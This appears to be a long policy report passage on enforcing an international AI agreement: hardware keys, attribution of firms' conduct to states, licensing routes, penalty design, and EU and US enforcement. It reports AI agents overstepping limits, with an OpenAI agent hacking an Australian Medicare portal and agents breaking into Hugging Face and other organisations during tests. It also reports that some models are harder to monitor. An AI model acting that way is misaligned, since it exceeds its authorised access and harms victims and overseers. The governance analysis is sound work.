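A more ambitious answer is to build the sanction into the chips. Finke describes proposals in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Enforcement would then not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a great power after a breach. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such preventive controls to income tax that an employer deducts before paying wages.

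In *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain how rivals might trust such a chip. Each bloc would design and make its own security processor, and every instruction would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would not be enough to defeat the other's. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

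Inspectors would also take chips from the factory at random and examine them closely. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. The chance would be above 99 per cent if 5,000 chips were compromised, but below 10 per cent if only 100 were. Random testing would therefore work well against a plan to compromise enough chips for a large secret training run. It would seldom detect a plan to steal a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough for that.

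The main obstacle is that the keys would let Beijing stop American training runs and Washington stop Chinese ones, including during a crisis over Taiwan. Both governments might tolerate a key that controls only new training runs above the limit and doesn't affect existing services. Millions of older chips without the mechanism would also remain in use, so inspectors would have to register and monitor them for years. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all the hardware mechanisms are ready to deploy. An agreement that begins soon therefore cannot depend on them.

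#### Reputation

Finke expects that without such hardware, the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply. Their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. He says reputation matters most if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with those without it, which is uncertain.

Governments have left or suspended international agreements even when they knew that other states would object. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice moved to leave the Paris Agreement, and Russia suspended its participation in New START. Concern for reputation probably does more to discourage secret violations, which mark a government as a liar, than to discourage open exits with proper notice. It would have the least influence on a government that expected a decisive lead in AI.

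For now, the United States and China can rely on little more than the threat to stop complying themselves. That threat is probably enough to keep both countries reporting incidents and giving advance notice of large training runs. A strict training limit would need either working hardware controls or fear on both sides of what the other's next model might do.

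## When private firms build and run the systems

The sanctions discussed so far apply to states, but most of the training runs and accidents that worry governments will happen inside companies. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, and international law does not automatically treat a company's act as the act of its host state. An AI agreement therefore has to specify when a government is responsible for its firms' actions and what happens to the firms themselves.

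### When a state answers for a firm

In international law, attribution means treating a person's or group's act as a state's act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its own ministries and armed forces, and of private bodies when they exercise public powers. It is responsible for anyone else's acts only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopted their conduct as its own. The test of control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a government that buys a developer's models, or even owns shares in the firm,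 would not be responsible for a training run unless it had directed that run.

A state can still be at fault for failing to act. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, though it did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. It also held Iran responsible for the occupation itself once Iran's leaders had endorsed it.

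Due diligence is the duty to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained how it applies when a state sponsors a private firm. Nauru wanted to sponsor a firm exploring the deep seabed, and feared that it could not pay if the firm caused damage. The judges answered that a sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and enforce them, with more effort for riskier activities. It does not have to guarantee the firm's behaviour, and it is not liable for the damage if it has met these duties.

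They also refused to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because firms might then register in "sponsoring States of convenience". A support phase could create the same problem, since a developer might move to a state whose regulator is still learning. Drafters can avoid this by applying the firm's duties in full, whatever phase its host state is in. Until the regulator is ready, borrowed inspectors can check the firm's compliance.

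Governments disagree about whether they already have a duty of due diligence for harm done through computer networks. France and the Netherlands accept this duty, but the United States has said there is too little state practice to call it binding law. An AI agreement should therefore state the duty explicitly.

Space law is stricter. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. A state must authorise its companies' space activities and continually supervise them. These terms were a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which had not. On the usual reading, a state answers for its company's breach of the treaty even if it supervised the company carefully.

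The American start-up Swarm Technologies tested this arrangement in 2018. US regulators had refused to license its four tiny satellites, fearing they would be too small to track, but the company launched them from India anyway. The Federal Communications Commission then fined it $900,000. Governments have good reason to pursue their companies for launches abroad, because they answer for those companies' satellites.

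A rule like Article VI would suit training runs above an agreed limit, which are few and expensive enough for a government to license one by one. It would be much less suitable for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), because one developer can run billions of agent sessions and no government can supervise each of them. Due diligence is the more realistic standard for agents.

### Two switches

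An agreement that covers private firms needs two switches, each with its own trigger. The firm switch moves a developer from advice to penalties, which its host state normally imposes under national law. The state switch moves the host state from support to sanctions if it fails to deal with the developer. They can be in different positions, as these examples show:

| | Host state gets support | Host state faces sanctions |
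|---|---|---|
| **Firm gets advice** | A firm misreads a rule, and the regulator is too new to explain it | A firm behaves well, but its government refuses to pass the promised law |
| **Firm faces penalties** | A firm hides a breach from a regulator with too few testers | A firm hides a breach, and its government protects it |

Cases in which a firm is guilty and its regulator is weak will probably be common in the early years. If a single decision moved both from support to sanctions, the parties to the agreement would have to excuse both or punish both.

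Financial support and training should go to the regulator, because a frontier developer needs no grant and usually understands its models better than any official does. The firm should supply access to its models, to the records of what its agents have done and to engineers who can explain both, and regulators need a legal right to this access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but MLex (2026) describes it as nonregulatory, so it depends largely on developers' cooperation or on other agencies' powers.

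### When the state switch should move

Reviewers should recommend sanctions against a host state only if it knew or should have known of the breach, had the legal power and enough time to act, and still made no genuine effort to do so.

*Legal powers* include general laws that nobody has yet tried on AI. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, notes that no court has ruled on how the main US computer crime law applies to frontier models. A prosecutor could argue that a firm was reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, gave it some internet access and told it to exploit software flaws. A law professor quoted by MLex thinks that state attorneys general could use consumer protection law, which is more flexible. A host state with such options should try them before claiming that it lacks the power to act. If its courts reject the case, the state does lack that power, and the other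 parties can give it a deadline to pass a new law.

A state has to be treated as knowing what a competent regulator would have found out. Otherwise, the less a government asked its developers, the safer it would be from sanctions. A state that still has no incident reporting office after the agreed deadline for setting one up should no longer be able to plead ignorance.

The *time* a government has to act should run from that knowledge and depend on the danger. It may need only a day to pause a risky training run but a month to open a proper inquiry into a late report.

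*Action* is the hardest to judge, because a government can open an inquiry that it never means to finish. The International Criminal Court faces the same problem, since it may take a case only if the state concerned is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. Its statute lists signs of unwillingness, such as unjustified delay, a lack of independence and proceedings meant to shield the accused. An AI agreement could use the same signs, but it should not count a lost case against the government, because honest prosecutors also lose cases.

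If the parties wait for the host state to finish dealing with its firm before they start their own procedure, the delays add up. Suppose the host has 60 days, and the 50-day timetable proposed earlier for ruling on a state's breach starts only afterwards. A ruling would then take 110 days, long enough for METR's time horizon to nearly double if it doubles every four months. The inspectorate could shorten this by collecting evidence during the host's 60 days. Its power to pause a dangerous run should not depend on whether the host has moved to sanctions against the firm, or the parties to sanctions against the host.

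### Three ways to supervise developers

The simplest route is national licensing, in which each government licenses its own developers and punishes those that break the terms. The government has courts, police and direct legal authority, so it can act within days, and the developer's secrets stay in the country. But foreign governments have to trust that it is enforcing the rules.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second route, in which an international organisation certifies whole jurisdictions rather than firms. National regulators would still deal with the developers. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted the common standards and could reliably enforce them. It would judge results as well as laws, much as the Financial Action Task Force does.

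The standards they sketch would require three kinds of licence. The first covers each large model, for example any that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. The second covers firms that train such models, and these firms would have to show good security and a record of compliance. The third covers data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. A developer that evaded its own regulator would still need a data centre operator willing to risk its licence.

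Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and states would have to organise to avoid it. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement could fall back to voluntary restrictions or collapse.

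The proposal fits staged enforcement well because the organisation could support states that lack staff by monitoring firms for them. But it covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by moving it under military authority. Customs officers cannot see whether a foreign model wrote part of a bank's software, so the import rule would work best for AI services that a developer sells under its own name. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would be subject to these rules, and such a firm may well prefer a national regulator to foreign inspectors.

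The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), by scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), divides the work similarly. Developers would have to convince their domestic authorities that their systems are safe, and states would hold one another to the common standards through incentives and penalties such as conditional market access.

Under the third route, an international body supervises firms directly, as the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has done since the late 1950s. European Commission inspectors check private nuclear companies' records and materials. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel maker, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration, and the European Court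 of Justice upheld the decision. Outside administration would be useful for AI because it changes who controls a developer without cutting off its customers. But Euratom's members had already accepted a common court and a common executive, and they were not competing with one another for a military lead.

| Route | Who checks the firm | What happens if the national regulator fails | Main weakness |
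|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | The national regulator | Nothing, unless the treaty adds a state switch | Other states cannot see whether enforcement is real |
| Certification of jurisdictions | The national regulator, under international audit | The country loses its certificate and market access | Importers may depend on the country's models |
| Direct supervision | An international inspectorate | The inspectorate can still act against the firm | States fear for their secrets and control |

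Certification is probably the best general choice, because it includes both switches from support to sanctions and leaves the developer's code with the developer's own government. The agreement could reserve direct supervision for a few declared training clusters, which the other parties will want to inspect themselves.

### How aviation rates regulators

Most airlines are commercial businesses that fly across borders, and governments have long had to decide whether to trust one another's supervision of them. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires states to recognise the certificates other states issue to aircraft and crew, as long as they meet the minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national regulators under a compulsory programme since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, enough qualified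 inspectors and the power to stop an unsafe operator, and the country then submits a plan to correct any problems they find. If a regulator lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum standards, ICAO can declare a significant safety concern, which it reports to the other members and, if the problem persists, to the public.

ICAO's members can close their markets to foreign airlines, a power ICAO itself lacks. The United States began rating foreign aviation regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those carriers'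 flights under an American flight number.

This penalty is clever because it hurts even well-run airlines, which gives them a strong reason to press their own government for a better regulator. It also stops airlines from growing without stranding their passengers. Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American routes, lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. Thailand resolved ICAO's safety concern in 2017 but did not regain its American rating until 2025. Its national airline had stopped flying to the United States before the downgrade, so the government had much less reason to hurry.

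An AI agreement could copy the freeze. Developers from a downgraded country could keep serving existing foreign customers, but could not release new models abroad or rent additional computing power there. The freeze would affect a firm with a large home market only slowly, and would barely affect one that sells nothing abroad.

Aviation also shows that a regulator with a good rating can still make a bad decision about one product. The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later, after most other major regulators. No audit of the American system had prevented the crashes. Importing states should therefore keep the right to suspend a single dangerous model from a fully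 certified country.

### Penalties for firms

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement against firms as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator explains the rule and persuades the firm to comply. The higher levels are, in order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm resists and moves back down once it cooperates.

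They argue that managers have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes every lapse teaches well-meaning managers to hide problems and call their lawyers, but less scrupulous managers exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator seldom has to take away a licence if everyone knows that it can.

Frontier AI complicates both ends of this pyramid. At the top, a government may be unable to revoke the licence of a developer whose models run in its hospitals and ministries, and the developer will know this. The threat of sanctions is more credible if the regulator can suspend new training while existing services continue. At the bottom, the exception made for states should also apply to firms, so a firm that conceals a breach or trains above the limit should face penalties at once.

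Research on pollution control offers evidence for both cooperation and deterrence. A 2015 statistical study of chemical plants with wastewater discharge limits measured, along several dimensions, how cooperative or coercive the enforcement relationship was between regulator and plant. Plants with more cooperative relationships had better environmental management. However, the study measured management practices linked to compliance, not the discharges themselves, and all the plants faced legal limits that the authorities could enforce.

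Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the earlier evidence at a time when many American states wanted the federal Environmental Protection Agency to rely more on cooperation. He concluded that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He found relatively little evidence about programmes that help firms comply, so their value remains uncertain. He recommended keeping deterrence as the basis and adding more help, more flexible penalties and mandatory disclosure.

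The two findings can be reconciled, because an inspector's help may well improve a plant whose managers know it could be fined. Neither source supports offering help with no prospect of a penalty. Both concern factories that inspectors can visit repeatedly and compare with many others, so the findings apply more to routine AI duties, such as security and record-keeping, than to a race to build the most capable model.

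### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent hacked into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had assigned the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

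No international agreement applied. Suppose one had required developers to report such an incident within 48 hours of discovering it, and given host states 30 days from learning of it to open an inquiry. The dates below come from Information Age, TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, and Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

| Date | What happened | Which clock |
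|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | OpenAI's duty to detect the breach begins |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach in a review of past runs | The 48 hours for reporting start |
| 13 August | No report yet | OpenAI's report is due |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs the portal | The report arrives 28 days late |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | Australia has enough to file a complaint |
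| 22 September | OpenAI briefs Australian officials on the technical details | Australia can add evidence |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The United States knows by now, so its 30 days start at the latest |
| 24 October | | The United States must have opened an inquiry |

The firm switch could therefore have moved on 13 August, eight weeks after the breach. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a fair reason to delay the full report, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning sooner. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, after it had begun to monitor its test models in real time.

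OpenAI's conduct probably belongs at the civil-fine level of the pyramid. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, and the firm reported its own breach, apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). But OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so it had no excuse for treating the Medicare breach it found in August as routine. It also sent its report to a public mailbox for security tips.

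OpenAI has faced no penalty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome a duty to do so. The government accepted 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these ask officials only to consider a reporting rule and set no start date. One recommendation suggests a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent, which would apply the due diligence standard to firms.

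The United States' responsibility for the breach would have depended on the legal rule. Under ordinary attribution, it would not have been responsible, because it did not direct the agent. Under a rule like Article VI, it would have been responsible from 18 June, before anyone in government could have known. Under due diligence, reviewers would examine what it did once it knew. If the agreement had also required OpenAI to notify its own government by 13 August, the American deadline would have been 12 September instead of 24 October. Under that requirement, OpenAI's silence would also have delayed the state's switch from support to sanctions, which is a reason to let the victim start the host state's deadline period by sending its own notice.

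Reviewers would then examine the American response. The United States had the legal power to act, as its export controls on Anthropic's models had shown. An inquiry by 24 October that obtained OpenAI's records would have been enough to avoid sanctions, even if it ended without a fine.

Australia also needed help, despite being a rich country. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, and Services Australia opened OpenAI's e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's own AI safety institute. An earlier audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep its services running or restore them after a serious incident. A contact point staffed around the clock would have cost little, and an AI agreement should require one from every party before relying on 48-hour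 reports.

### Firms that move

A developer that dislikes its regulator can register in another country within weeks. Moving a large data centre takes far longer, but the developer can quickly rent computing power abroad instead. Drafters should therefore assign duties to every state that has power over the developer. The state where it is headquartered would supervise its management, the state that hosts the computers would check the training run, and the states where it sells could refuse its products. One state should lead in each case, since otherwise each may wait for the others to act.

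An open enforcement case against a developer should continue if the developer moves to another country. Member states could agree not to license a developer that has left another member state until it has settled its penalties there, and not to let it transfer its model weights in the meantime. These rules would not bind states outside the agreement. If a developer moves to one of those states, members can only apply the limits on chips and markets that they would apply to any non-member.

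### States that shield a national champion

Governments may protect a leading developer because it employs voters, pays taxes or serves the armed forces. The Volkswagen scandal shows that this can happen even among close partners. In September 2015, American regulators announced that the company had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. European governments that had approved the cars were much slower to act. In December 2016, almost 15 months after the American announcement, the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for not applying their own penalties to the company. This in effect extended enforcement from the company to the governments responsible for policing it.

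Volkswagen paid the most where it was a foreign company. Countries that buy AI services can likewise fine a foreign developer under their own law, as the EU's AI Act allows, without waiting for the developer's host state to act. Australia plans a regulator with similar powers. However, such a fine may provoke the host state. Washington has already criticised Australia's rules for technology firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If many importing countries adopted the same penalties in advance, the host state would find it harder to single out one of them for retaliation.

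Ayres and Braithwaite would also guard against regulators growing too close to an industry by giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to bring cases it neglects. For frontier AI, some of that information would be too dangerous to share widely. An agreement could instead give it to a few vetted organisations, with the right to alert the international inspectorate.

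### Penalties too small to matter

As with states, a penalty deters a firm only if it exceeds the gain from the breach divided by the chance of detection. Idling 100,000 advanced chips for 30 days would cost about $144 million, by the earlier estimate. If a developer had a 30 per cent chance of being caught ignoring such a pause, only a fine of more than $480 million would deter it, far more than the $900,000 that Swarm paid.

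Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the fine. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for computing power, enforced through random audits and escalating penalties so that compliance costs less than evasion. Selling the permits would also raise money to train auditors in countries that have few. Tradable permits may be a poor fit for the gravest risks, since a firm should not be able to buy the right to train a model that nobody can control, but random audits would work without a permit market.

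If the reporting clock starts only at discovery, heavy fines for late reports give a careless developer a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search billions of past runs. The agreement should therefore require regular searches and start the clock when a competent search would have found the breach. It can also reward prompt, honest reporting. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia is expected to give firms that report in time some protection from penalties.

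Regulators could also set penalties in time instead of money. A developer that reported 28 days late would have to suspend its largest training run for 28 days. With 100,000 chips, that would cost about $134 million in idle hardware, and more if a rival was close behind. The penalty would grow with the developer's operations, and the regulator would not have to estimate the firm's revenue. A developer between training runs should pay a fine instead, because it would have nothing to suspend.

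## How governments have staged enforcement against AI developers

No treaty yet allows penalties against a frontier AI developer, but the European Union and several American states have passed laws that do. These laws provide the first evidence of how AI firms behave when a support period ends and penalties become possible. The EU's AI Act is the most complete example, because it gave developers a year in which they had legal duties but could not be fined.

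### The European Union's year of support

The Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and often underlie other companies' products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

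Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, these duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines applied only a year later. In the meantime, providers were to work informally with the AI Office (the European Commission department that supervises these models), and the office would help them comply, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

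The main support was a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is meant for the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the AI Office then focuses on checking that they follow it. Providers that do not sign have to justify their own measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that they may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

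In the first year, the AI Office would also assume good faith and help signatories catch up if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. The Commission wrote on one page that the office "will not" treat such signatories as having broken their commitments, and on another that it "will not necessarily" do so. A company deciding whether to admit a shortfall would want to know which applied, so a treaty that offers leniency should define it once.

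This support cost the EU little because it consisted of guidance, legal certainty and access to officials. Rich developers probably value these more than a grant. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What the fixed date gained and lost

The year of support ended on a fixed date, regardless of what each company had done with it. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that in July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral AI, asked for a two-year postponement of the Act's dates. A Commission spokesman refused, saying "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In practice, general-purpose models did have a grace period, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone,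 but its end date did not move.

Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The code of practice had also been late, appearing only three weeks before the duties for models began, but companies then had more than a year to apply it before fines were possible. Regulators can defend a deadline more easily when companies have received the promised standards and guidance well before it.

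Because the date was fixed, the AI Office could use its powers without first showing that anyone had failed, and it did so within about three weeks. It also knew when it would need more staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began.

But without a review at the end of the year, the office had to find out afterwards who had complied. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that more than 30 companies had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the office's informal talks on compliance. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said that about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. On either count, a sizeable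 group had failed to carry out one of the less demanding duties despite a year of help and the prospect of fines. The office sensibly sent these companies some of its first formal requests. A treaty could likewise set a single date for enforcement to begin for all parties, and reviewers could use each party's record to decide whom to examine first.

The fixed date also came too late for the summer's most serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so the Commission may be able to punish only what the two companies did, or failed to do, from 2 August. Models on the market before August 2025 have an even longer grace period, until 2 August 2027. Drafters could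 avoid such gaps by letting a serious incident end the grace period early for the firm involved.

### From questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office can respond in steps, much like the pyramid of penalties for firms. It can ask for information, evaluate the model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The dates below come mainly from Mätzler, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The date of the replies comes only from *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, on the French technology site KultureGeek.

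| Date | What the Commission did | What it meant for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Gained its enforcement powers | Fines became possible |
| 24 August | Sent the first requests for information, on safety and on copyright | A missing or misleading answer can lead to a fine |
| 12 October | Published draft procedural rules for AI systems | Nothing until it adopts them |
| 6 November | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents | They had to explain what happened and what they had changed |
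| 24 November | Received their replies | Officials began to assess them |
| December or January | Plans to open formal proceedings | A case could end in a fine |

The first requests were more likely sent on 24 August than on 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received a request. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission first contacted the two developers about the incidents in October.

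Mätzler notes that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring such a request, while under the Act's separate rules for AI systems a company does not have to answer one. The letters on safety also came with guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model, so the office kept helping companies after it gained the power to punish them.

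In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials had said in July that both companies told them of the first incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Yet in November, Virkkunen said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Both accounts can be true, since a company can report only the incidents it has noticed.

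Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament raised the same weakness. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. For now, employees may be the best independent source of information. The AI Office has opened a secure inbox where they can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but they must give their names and cannot use it for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

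It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Its research and development exemption was meant to protect work on products not yet on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and KultureGeek points out that providers of the riskiest models must reduce risks from developing them. The view that the Act applies seems stronger for a developer that already sells such models in Europe, but no court has considered it. An international agreement could prevent this dispute by stating that its safety duties begin with training.

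In November, about 16 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had only reached the stage of asking specific questions. The Kyoto Protocol's expedited procedure allowed 14 weeks for an entire case. Under the October draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. These rules cover fines for AI systems such as a chatbot built by the developer of the underlying model, but not fines for the models themselves.

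### How large the fine could be

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

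OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). If its turnover for the year had been exactly $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The actual maximum for a fine imposed in 2026 is probably lower, because annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates the total for a year of fast growth. But if the Commission decides the case in 2027, the maximum will depend on sales in 2026. On sales of $40 billion, it would be $1.2 billion. A company growing this fast raises its own maximum fine by delaying the case, and this would be a useful feature to copy in an AI agreement.

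Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' sales. By the earlier estimate, deterring a developer from ignoring a 30-day pause would take a fine of $480 million, which is below the $600 million ceiling. But that estimate included only the cost of idle chips, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. An order to restrict a model could hurt a developer more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system could do more damage than a single penalty.

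An EU fine could also provoke the developers' host state. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states can regulate the AI developers headquartered there. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

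This turns a company's own promises into legal duties. But the company still writes the promises and can weaken them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that in September 2026 California also became the first state to pass a law on AI audit standards.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

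Without coordinating, the three states have put the duties in a reasonable order. Publication comes first, then faster incident reports, then outside audits once there has been time to find auditors. All three states rely on calendar dates, and none offers anything like the EU's code of practice. A company with lawyers and engineers can manage without such a code, but a national regulator in a poor country could not be expected to learn its job from a deadline alone.

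The fines are tiny for the largest developers. With annual revenue of $20 billion, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A state could combine fines for several violations, and a public lawsuit might worry investors more than the fine. Still, the fines alone would hardly deter a company that hoped to gain a week's lead over a rival.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside auditors and strong internal controls against hacking. The Associated Press reported that it also provides for a committee of each company's board. PYMNTS reported that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

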